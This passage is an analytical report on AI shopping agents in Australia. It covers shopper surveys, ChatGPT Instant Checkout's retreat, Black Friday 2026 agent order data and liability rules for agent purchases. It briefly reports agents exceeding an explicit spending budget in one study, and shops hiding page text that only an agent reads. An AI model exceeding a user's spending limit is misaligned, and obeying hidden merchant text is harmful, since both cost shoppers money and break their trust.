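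The polling firm could also measure the effect of Visa's video by showing it to a random half of each group. To test the payments industry's view, it could promise a random half of the last group a full refund for any purchase they didn't want. If the promise led many more people to accept unsupervised purchases, fear of a costly mistake would explain much of the reluctance.

Commerce and PayPal could clarify what the 4% measures by publishing the survey question and the answers respondents could choose from.

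## What shoppers do when an AI can complete the purchase

More shoppers should come to want AI help at checkout if they are waiting for better protection or better agents. But if they only ever want an adviser, few will want that help even once agents are safe and competent. We can't tell which is true from Logica's survey, because it recorded stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or would do. Since September 2025, however, several companies have let customers buy through an AI, mostly in the United States, and some have disclosed how much those customers bought.

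### What Australians can use

Most AI shopping tools available to Australians send them to a store to pay. ChatGPT finds and compares products, but the shopper generally pays through the merchant's checkout, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Woolworths' Olive fills a basket, but the customer makes the payment. OpenAI has twice launched payments inside ChatGPT, both times only for Americans. The Australian purchases that Mastercard announced in January were trials.

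Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok instead shop much as a person would. They open the shop's website, add the product to the cart, fill in the forms and pay, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of live figures from a company that screens online orders for fraud. The shop doesn't have to sign up to anything, so such an agent could buy from an Australian retailer wherever its developer offers it.

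Meta introduced Muse in September 2026, about five months after Logica finished its survey, so probably few of the 1,000 Australians surveyed had used AI at checkout when they answered.

### Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how an American who asked for gifts for a ceramics lover would see products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. After tapping it, the user confirmed the order, address and payment details without leaving the chat, and the merchant took the payment and sent the goods. Users could buy only one item at a time, and at first only from American sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. More than a million merchants using Shopify's online store software were "coming soon".

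Instant Checkout had much of the protection that payment companies recommend. Users confirmed each step, and each payment token worked only for a set amount and merchant. If a lack of safeguards were the main thing holding shoppers back, Instant Checkout should have done reasonably well.

Etsy didn't see a large volume of sales through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, a spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart had put about 200,000 products into the service. Daniel Danker, the executive in charge, told WIRED that shoppers bought these products inside the chat at a third of the rate for products that required a click through to Walmart's website.

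In March 2026, OpenAI scaled the feature back. It said the first version hadn't given merchants enough flexibility, and that it would let them use their own checkouts while it worked on product discovery. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* noted that the company's earlier statement had included the word "temporary".

Much of the low sales volume is due to how few products were available. In early March, Shopify's president said that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shoppers who never see a "Buy" button can't use it or refuse it, so total sales are a poor measure of trust.

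Walmart's conversion rate is more informative because it accounts for how few people saw the products. Danker mostly blamed the design. Walmart's customers build a basket over several days, adding peanut butter one day and a birthday gift another, and they feared that buying items one by one would bring them five separate boxes. Vitamins and protein supplements did sell well, as did items expensive enough to avoid a delivery or small-basket fee, according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped*. That suggests buyers cared about delivery costs, which have nothing to do with trusting an AI. The service also didn't always show current product information, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*.

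Walmart's comparison wasn't an experiment, and the products on sale inside ChatGPT differed from the ones that required a click, so some of the gap may come from the products. Walmart also had a reason to prefer its own checkout, where it can suggest an HDMI cable to someone buying a television. In August, PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026) reported that other retailers also wanted to market products through AI but keep the transactions and customer data.

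Distrust probably played some part. An Expedia executive told Modern Retail that travellers prefer to book with a brand they trust rather than inside an AI platform. But this is distrust of an unfamiliar place to pay, which people can feel without minding who makes the decision. With Instant Checkout, the shopper still chose the product and pressed the button, just as on Walmart's website, so its failure is weak evidence for the adviser view. It is stronger evidence against the payments industry's view, because tokens and confirmation screens weren't enough to make a clumsy checkout popular.

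### Amazon's and PayPal's services

Amazon's "Buy for Me" lets shoppers order from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon, and PayPal provides the checkout inside Perplexity. Both services started in the United States. PYMNTS's *Consumers Warm Up to AI Shopping Tools Across Generations* describes them but gives no sales figures for either. Forter's data hints that their sales may be low. It named six agents that placed orders on its network in the last week of November 2026. Their shares add up to 100%, and neither Amazon nor Perplexity is among them. But Forter sees only orders from the merchants it works with, and it might not recognise every order placed by an agent.

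If few people use these services, distrust of the company is less likely to be the cause than it was for ChatGPT. Amazon's customers already trust it with their cards, and when Visa's survey asked Australians whose shopping agent they would be comfortable using, they named PayPal most often.

"Buy for Me" may have few uses. Amazon customers need it only for products Amazon doesn't sell, and the title of PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) indicates that Amazon already gets most AI-assisted purchases. Perplexity, by contrast, has to get its users into other companies' stores, and in November 2025 Amazon sued it for allegedly sending agents into Amazon's site without permission.

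### OpenAI's second attempt

In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to build Visa's payment tools into its agents. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), the aim was for agents to eventually complete transactions without users checking out manually every time. Users would set spending caps, choose which merchants an agent could pay, and decide when it had to ask for approval.

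OpenAI followed with a more cautious product. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent. The check is a face scan, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). OpenAI chose to start with approved purchases rather than unsupervised ones under a spending cap. It also limited the wallet to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers, a small share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so low sales in the first few months would mostly reflect that limit.

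### Black Friday 2026

The Black Friday to Cyber Monday sales of 27 to 30 November were the first since Muse launched. Muse overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's app rankings ten days after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Many more people than a year earlier therefore had an agent that could buy from ordinary shops.

Few shoppers used AI to complete a purchase on Black Friday. Manic (2026) reported in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that over half of shoppers used AI to choose products, but agents placed about one order in 6,150. Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders over the weekend. Landymore (2026) compared that in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same weekend in 2025. On those figures, agents accounted for about $1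 in every $2,000.

Orders placed by AI agents on Forter's network still grew very fast. Agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, and by late November their weekly orders were 16 times the level at the start of September.

| Agent | Share of agents' orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September–November | How it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 53% | $229 | Uses the shop's own pages |
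| Grok | 19% | $283 | Uses the shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT | 18% | $238 | Through a checkout the shop shares with it |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Uses the shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | $235 | Uses the shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Through a checkout the shop shares with it |

The share of agents' orders that went through shops' own pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% in the last week of November. This fits the idea that a lack of products held Instant Checkout back, because orders rose sharply once agents could buy from shops that had made no special arrangements for them. Muse's popularity may have mattered just as much, since it came from a company with an enormous audience.

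Google's 2% is low given that some retailers had backed its approach. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that in March, while Walmart was retreating from checkout inside ChatGPT, the clothing company Gap announced that shoppers could buy its products directly in Google's Gemini.

People who did use agents also spent more than surveys suggest. About half of the fairly willing Americans in Ipsos's survey would cap an AI's spending below $50, but on Forter's network only 26% of agents' orders were that small, and 10% were over $500. Agents' orders averaged $218 over the Black Friday period, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Early users are probably richer or keener on technology than the people Ipsos asked, and Forter's figures include travel, where agents' orders averaged $509. Still, some people will trust an agent with a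 large purchase. The figures also conflict with the estimate Mastercard cited in July, which implied that purchases involving agents were smaller than average.

Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called this "a three-month-old technology" and said that consumers who use it seem to be coming back. Repeat purchases would be good evidence that using the technology overcomes shoppers' reluctance, but Tedeschi gave no figure for them.

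Some users will have had a reason not to return. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a test in which Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

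### People who are willing but don't buy

For at least a year, far more shoppers have been interested in buying through AI than have done so. Radial commissioned two surveys of 1,000 Americans each, in December 2025 and January 2026. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reported that 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, while 6% had done so.

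When Radial asked, Instant Checkout had few shops and Muse didn't exist, so the 52-point gap doesn't mean that 52% of people tried to buy and backed out. The 58% also came with conditions, since 53% of respondents would require approval before any purchase and 39% would need to be able to review or cancel purchases without penalty. Even the 6% may be too high, because someone who clicked from a chatbot to a shop and paid there could reasonably have said yes.

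Shoppers had more opportunity to buy through AI agents by Black Friday 2026, but distrust still can't explain why agents placed so few orders. Wahba reported that 23% of American adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them. If those people shopped as much as everyone else and had used an agent for one purchase in every hundred, agents would have placed about one order in 430, roughly 14 times as many as they did. Most people who say they would trust an AI to buy things evidently rarely ask it to.

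Some of them won't have had a suitable agent, and others may have tried one that chose badly. Many probably bought things the way they always do. Surveys can therefore overstate people's willingness to use agents as well as their resistance, and purchases through agents might not rise much even if more people say they are comfortable with AI at checkout.

### Whether AI leads people to buy more

*New study reveals how AI is reshaping how people shop online* (Cawley, August 2026) reported that agentic AI did not yet boost purchasing. Retailers would have more reason to support agents if agents increased sales.

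Holiday season figures look more encouraging for retailers. According to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that sales grew 69% faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers. For example, if sales grew by 5% at traditional retailers, they grew by about 8.5% at those brands.

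Neither result shows that AI caused the extra spending. As with Walmart's Sparky, bigger spenders may be more likely to use AI, and a retailer that can afford to build an agent may already have been growing faster.

### Whether attitudes are changing

Omnisend, a marketing software company, reported the largest change in attitudes so far. According to PYMNTS, 32% of consumers were reluctant to let AI complete the checkout in August 2025, down from 66% six months earlier. If reluctance really halved that quickly, the payments industry could expect the rest to disappear soon.

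There are good reasons to doubt the fall. PYMNTS doesn't give the wording of either question. The same 32% appears in Omnisend's July 2025 survey of 1,027 Australians, but ChannelNews' *Over Half of Aussies Using AI for Online Shopping* describes this group as saying they "would not trust AI to make purchases". Many reluctant people wouldn't go that far, so a switch from one wording to the other could lower the figure without anyone changing their mind. The two reports may not describe the same survey, since PYMNTS says 85% of respondents had concerns about AI shopping and ChannelNews says 84%.

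The timing is also odd, as the fall happened before Instant Checkout launched. Consumers had few AI tools for buying things then, so few can have become more relaxed by using them.

Ipsos did repeat its questions in two Canadian surveys on groceries, and found almost no change. But the second survey, in July 2026, came before Muse, so the surveys can't show how personal agents have affected opinion since.

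Orders placed by agents can rise 197-fold while most shoppers' attitudes stay the same. When agents place only one order in 6,150, a small group of enthusiasts can multiply their orders many times over. Agents' share would have to double about six times to reach 1% of orders. That would take less than five months at the pace Forter recorded that autumn, or six years if the share doubled once a year. A few months of data after a popular launch aren't enough to show which pace is more realistic.

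### The comparison with mobile wallets

People who expect reluctance to fade often point to earlier technologies, as Cognizant did with e-commerce and mobile phones. Mobile wallets such as Apple Wallet and Google Wallet are a closer match, because using them also meant trusting a new way to pay. Australia has unusually good data on them from *Consumer Payment Behaviour in Australia* (2026), a study by the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the country's central bank. About 1,200 people recorded every payment they made for a week in late 2025. These diaries show what people did, so they avoid most of the problems with stated preferences.

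| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Made a contactless payment with a mobile device during the week | 35% | 43% |
| Share of card payments made with a device | 31% | about 40% |

Wallet use had already risen sharply between 2019 and 2022, even among people aged 65 and over, whose use doubled to about 19%. Yet more than half of Australians didn't pay with a phone or watch during the week, even though doing so takes little effort and most shops accept it.

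The comparison with phone wallets works best for purchases the shopper approves. A parent who pays for a microscope with a phone still picks the microscope, and much the same is true if an agent fills in the order and waits for the parent's face scan. People could get used to that as they got used to wallets. In an unsupervised purchase, the agent may also pick the microscope, and we can't tell from the wallet figures whether people will accept that.

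Automatic payments are a better guide to how people feel about paying without a final check. They made up about 14% of transactions in the Reserve Bank's survey. Around 70% of household bill payments were automatic, more than three times the share in 2013. Australians are evidently willing to let software pay without asking them once they have chosen the company and the service. But paying an electricity bill involves no further choice, so this is much stronger evidence that they would let an agent buy the same dishwasher tablets every month than that they would let it shop for a present.

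Safeguards may not be enough to get shoppers to use a new way to pay. PayTo, an Australian service, lets people authorise a merchant to draw money from their bank account, see the details of each arrangement, and pause or cancel it. Card networks promise similar control over agents. Yet fewer than 5% of respondents had used PayTo in the past year. Of those who hadn't, 66% said their existing payment methods were good enough, 36% didn't know how to use it or lacked the tools, and only about 22% mentioned security or privacy. Shoppers may be just as indifferent to an agent that takes over only the last few clicks of a purchase.

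## Who bears the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Australian shoppers have fairly good protection against thieves and fake stores when an AI agent pays by card, but much less if the agent has permission to buy something and makes a bad purchase. Three sets of rules, all written for human shoppers, determine who pays. A banking code covers payments the customer didn't authorise, the card networks have rules on disputed payments, and the Australian Consumer Law covers the goods and how businesses describe them.

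### What counts as an unauthorised payment

The *ePayments Code* (2022) is a voluntary banking code administered by the financial regulator, ASIC. A bank or other payment provider that signs up must promise in its customer contracts to follow the Code. Customers unhappy with the result can usually complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. The Code doesn't bind shops, and it would bind an AI developer only if the developer provided payment services and signed up.

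The Code's rules on losses mainly cover unauthorised transactions, which exclude payments customers make themselves and payments someone else makes with the customer's "knowledge and consent". The drafters were probably thinking of a husband or a friend using the card, but a bank could argue that an agent is in the same position, or that it is only a tool and the customer made the payment. Either way, the customer would have no claim over a purchase they had agreed to.

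After an agent bought cinema tickets in January's Australian trial, Mastercard called the purchase "fully authorised with cardholder consent", according to Information Age's *AI shopping arrives in Australia, retailers revolt*. That consent is reassuring to shoppers who worry about theft, but a record of it would have helped the bank refuse a refund if the agent had bought tickets for the wrong film.

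Customers can also lose protection by sharing a passcode, such as a PIN, an internet banking password or a code sent by text message. They must not voluntarily disclose one to anyone, even a relative. If they do, and the bank proves that this contributed to an unauthorised payment, they can be liable for the full loss up to the time they report the problem. Pasting a bank's text-message code into a chat with an agent is therefore risky.

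There is an exception for services that the bank promotes, endorses or authorises. A bank doesn't endorse an agent just by using it internally or failing to block it. Banks testing agent payments could reduce the doubt by telling customers which agents they may give their passcode to.

A cautious shopper might instead load $250 onto a prepaid card and give the agent only that. This caps the loss, but the Code's liability rules don't apply to cards that can never hold more than $500. If someone misused such a card, the shopper could lose the whole $250 and have no claim under those rules.

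### Chargebacks and consumer law

A chargeback can help even when the shopper authorised the payment. The shopper complains to their bank, which can claim the money back from the store's bank under the card network's rules if, for example, the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. The Code doesn't require banks to seek chargebacks, but a bank that seeks one must suspend the customer's obligation to pay the disputed amount until the dispute ends.

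A shopper's ability to dispute a purchase depends on how the agent pays. The Customer Owned Banking Association (COBA), which represents mutual banks and credit unions, pointed out in its *RBA Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026) that payments made directly between bank accounts lack the card networks' mature systems for chargebacks and disputes. An agent that chose a bank transfer because it was cheaper for the shop could leave the shopper worse off.

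The Australian Consumer Law applies however the shopper pays. Goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer made known to the seller. If there is a major problem, the buyer can choose a refund or a replacement. Businesses must also not mislead shoppers, even by accident. But shoppers have no right to a refund if they just change their mind or order the wrong thing, and Australia, unlike the European Union, has no general cooling-off period for online purchases.

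The same law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill, so a shopper could have a claim against the company behind an agent as well as against the shop.

### The agent buys the wrong size

Suppose a shopper who wears a size 9 lets an agent spend up to $250 on running shoes. The agent pays $220 by card, and a pair of size 10s arrives.

If the agent ordered size 9 shoes and the shop packed size 10, the shop must fix the mistake because the shoes don't match the order. The shopper can rely on the consumer guarantees and, if the shop refuses to help, ask the bank for a chargeback.

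If the agent ordered a size 10, the shopper probably bears the loss. The price was within the limit, so the payment was authorised, and the shop sent what the agent ordered. Many shops would exchange unworn shoes, which might reduce the loss to the return postage, but that would be the shop's choice.

In practice, shops may bear the cost of more of these mistakes than the law requires. PaymentsJournal's *Searching for Trust in Agentic Commerce* gives the example of an agent that buys light blue shoes instead of dark blue, and reports that the burden often falls on the merchant. The small business ombudsman noted in its *Review of Payment Systems Regulation* (ASBFEO, 2026) that the fees for handling a dispute can exceed the value of the sale, so a small shop can lose less by giving in.

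The law is least clear on whether the shopper could recover the money from the agent's developer. In *Agentic AI*, the Australian law firm Mallesons argues that organisations will often be liable for what their AI agents do. Ordering a size 10 after a clear request for a size 9 looks like a lack of care. But a court would have to decide how much care people can reasonably expect from software that is known to make mistakes, and few shoppers would go to court over $220. The claim would be weaker if the shopper never gave a size and the agent guessed from an old order, and weaker still if the shopper had confirmed an order that clearly showed a size 10.

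The shop might be responsible if a faulty size chart led the agent to buy the wrong size. Responsibility is less clear if the shop hid text on the page that only an agent would read, because the ban on misleading conduct normally concerns what people are led to believe, and the shopper never saw the text. A court might still find that the shop misled the shopper through the agent.

### The agent buys from a fraudulent store

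Now suppose the agent finds the shoes for $180 on a convincing copy of a well-known brand's website. It pays by card, and nothing arrives.

The shopper would probably get the money back through a chargeback for non-delivery. If the store had disappeared, the loss would normally fall on the bank or payment company that had let it accept cards.

The ePayments Code protects customers from losses caused by a merchant's fraud only if the transaction was unauthorised. The shopper could argue that agreeing to buy shoes did not authorise a payment to a criminal. But people who are tricked into paying a fake store themselves have still made the payment, and a bank would probably treat the agent's purchase the same way.

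The Code would help if the store then used the card number to take another $400. Nobody agreed to that payment, so the shopper shouldn't have to bear the loss. If the agent had paid with a token limited to the first purchase, the second payment should have failed anyway.

Consumer law gives the shopper a claim against the store, but that claim is worth little if the owner is overseas or can't be found. Overseas spending makes up only 3% of Australian card transactions, yet the *Payments Monitor Newsletter* from AusPayNet, the payments industry's coordinating body, describes overseas card fraud as a major challenge.

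If the agent had paid by bank transfer, the shopper would have no chargeback and could easily lose the full $180. Parliament passed a Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, with detailed industry codes to follow. That August, AusPayNet's *Payments Monitor Newsletter* (2025) reported its concern about a related plan to let the complaints authority consider the receiving bank's role in a scam payment. AusPayNet wanted clearer guidance on how to divide responsibility when a scam involves several companies. If an AI agent made the payment, its developer would be involved too.

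### The agent spends more than $250

In the third case, the agent buys genuine shoes in the right size but pays $310. The latest models in Allouah's study almost never exceeded an explicit budget. However, *Agentic commerce: can the law of contract adapt?*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes another study in which agents shopping for phones went well over the maximum budget 10% of the time.

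Who bears the loss depends partly on where the shopper set the limit. If the limit was built into the payment token, the card network or bank should have declined the payment, and the shopper has a strong case for a refund. If the shopper only typed it into a chat, the bank received what looked like a normal payment and couldn't have known anything was wrong.

The Code doesn't settle what the shopper consented to in the second situation. The shopper could say that they never agreed to a $310 purchase, so all of it was unauthorised. The bank could reply that the shopper chose to give the agent access to their money, much as if they had lent a card to a friend who overspent. A compromise would treat only the extra $60 as unauthorised. The shopper's argument seems closest to the wording, because the Code refers to consent to a transaction rather than consent to use an account, though nobody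 wrote the clause with this situation in mind.

If the payment was unauthorised, how much the shopper owes depends largely on passcodes. The Code treats a token made from a card number the same way as the number itself.

| How the agent paid | Most the shopper would normally owe |
|---|---|
| With a stored card number or token, and no passcode or card was needed | Nothing |
| A passcode was needed, and the shopper had kept it secret or shared it only with a service the bank endorsed | $150 |
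| A passcode was needed, and the bank proves that the shopper contributed to the loss by wrongly sharing it | The full loss, within the account's balance and spending limits |

Clause 14 of the Code may offer another route to a refund. Under it, customers aren't liable for losses when a payment system accepts a transaction but fails to complete it according to their instructions. The clause covers systems provided by "third party payment initiators", which might include the company behind an agent. If so, the shopper could argue that the agent failed to follow an instruction to stay under $250. But the clause seems written for technical failures, such as a cash machine that debits an account without paying out, so a bank would probably resist this argument.

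A refund from the bank might not end the matter, because the shop has delivered what the agent ordered and will want either its money or its shoes. Whether the shopper has to honour the purchase is a question of contract law. Gilbert + Tobin set out several possible answers:

- The agent could count as a tool, so that its actions are the user's own. A Canadian tribunal took this approach when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes.
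- The law could treat the agent like a human representative who can commit the user to a deal. The difficulty is that the law of agency requires the representative to be a legal person, which software isn't.
- Setting up the agent could amount to an open offer to accept whatever terms it negotiates.

A United Nations model law takes a more limited approach, under which users aren't bound if they couldn't reasonably have expected what the AI did and the other side knew, or should have known, that they wouldn't expect it. The shopper would probably still have to pay for the shoes, since a shop selling a $310 pair has no reason to suspect a $250 limit. The shopper might not have to pay if the payment system showed the shop the limit, in which case a record of consent would protect the shopper as well as the bank.

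### The Reserve Bank's review

On 25 June 2026, two days after Commerce and PayPal published their survey, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) asked which parts of the payments system most needed its attention. Parliament had expanded the RBA's powers in December 2025 to cover more kinds of payment companies. The RBA noted in section 2.4 of its *Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026) that AI agents already helped people find and compare products, but could pay only in a small number of trials, with the consumer confirming each purchase first.

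The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) was mainly concerned that international technology companies and card networks were setting the rules. Most Australian debit cards can use either the domestic eftpos network or one run by Visa or Mastercard. If a shop can send a payment through the cheaper network, the networks have to compete on price. Agents may at first work only with the international networks, or may choose a payment method for its rewards rather than its cost. The RBA also knew that merchants paid extra fees on some agent payments.

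These issues affect shoppers indirectly. If accepting the $220 payment for running shoes costs the shop more, it may raise its prices. Since 1 October, it has been unable to add a surcharge for payments on the eftpos, Visa and Mastercard networks, so customers who never use an agent could share the cost.

In the section's last point, which is closer to what worries shoppers, the RBA expected more independent agents to lead to new kinds of fraud and to disputes over whether the consumer meant to pay or whether the purchase met their expectations. But it described the result as extra complexity and cost for merchants and payment companies, and didn't discuss how much shoppers might lose. It then asked whether agent payments raised problems of competition, efficiency or financial safety and, if so, what regulatory action it should consider.

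Submissions closed on 7 August. The RBA planned to publish its priorities by the end of 2026 and start consulting on them by mid-2027. It doesn't appear to have published them by early December. Even if they include agent payments, new rules are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Shoppers may have had little say in the review. The RBA's *Submissions on Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026) lists more than 50 organisations and individuals, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and the big four banks. CHOICE, Australia's best-known consumer group, isn't among them, although the RBA also received 25 confidential submissions. CHOICE sits on an AusPayNet advisory council but doesn't appear to have taken a public position on who should pay for an agent's mistakes.

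### Whether Australia needs new rules

According to Gilbert + Tobin, Treasury concluded that Australia's consumer protections were broad enough to make a special AI statute unnecessary, but that agents might require a rethink. There is a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. A shop that sends the wrong shoes has the same duties whether a person or an agent placed the order, and a developer can't avoid the law by blaming its software. Agents also still make very few purchases, so rules written now could fit later products badly.

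The Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman wants the Reserve Bank to make agent payments a priority for 2027. It argued that current rules assume an identifiable consumer gave the payment instruction, and that liability should rest with whoever has "meaningful control" over the decision. The Customer Owned Banking Association asked for clear rules on fraud when an agent pays with the cardholder's consent, and on losses from agents that make errors or are manipulated. The uncertainty they describe is real, although both represent businesses that could otherwise have to pay.

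Under the ombudsman's test, the developer would probably have to pay for the wrong-size running shoes, because it controls how the agent interprets instructions. The test would be harder to apply to the fake store, because the developer chose how the agent checks sellers, a payment company let the store accept cards, and the shopper may have told the agent to find the lowest price anywhere. "Meaningful control" is a sensible principle, but someone would still have to turn it into rules for settling a $180 dispute without a court case.

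Other bodies have backed broader reforms but haven't proposed how to handle agents' mistakes. ACCC (2025), a submission from the competition and consumer regulator, supported letting the RBA regulate all payment companies, including digital wallets. The Business Council of Australia (2026) cited agentic commerce as one reason for the government to update its plan for the payments system. The industry body AusPayNet, in its *Payments Monitor Newsletter* (2026), supported a draft law that would let a minister make the ePayments Code mandatory, and asked Treasury what the new code would cover and when it would be introduced. ASIC doesn't appear to have said how the current Code applies to AI agents.

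A mandatory code would be a good place to settle who bears the loss in cases like the $310 purchase. One clause could make any payment outside the customer's recorded instructions unauthorised, and another could say when customers may share a passcode with an agent. ASIC already has some power to change how the current Code applies, so shoppers might not have to wait for an AI statute.

Neither clause would help the shopper who received the wrong size, because that payment was within the limit. Yet Visa found that Australians were most concerned about whether an agent would buy the right thing. Someone would have to agree to cover purchases that were authorised but mistaken.

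American Express has started to do this voluntarily. Albu describes its promise to protect eligible customers and merchants from charges caused by an AI agent's errors, and Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* notes that the agent must be registered. Unusually, American Express deals directly with both the cardholder and the shop. Most other card purchases involve separate banks for the shopper and the shop, and the networks haven't yet changed their rules on which bank bears the loss when an agent pays.

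If the law made developers pay for these mistakes, they would have more reason to build reliable agents and to have them ask the shopper to confirm the size and price before every purchase. Unsupervised purchases could become safer but less common as a result.
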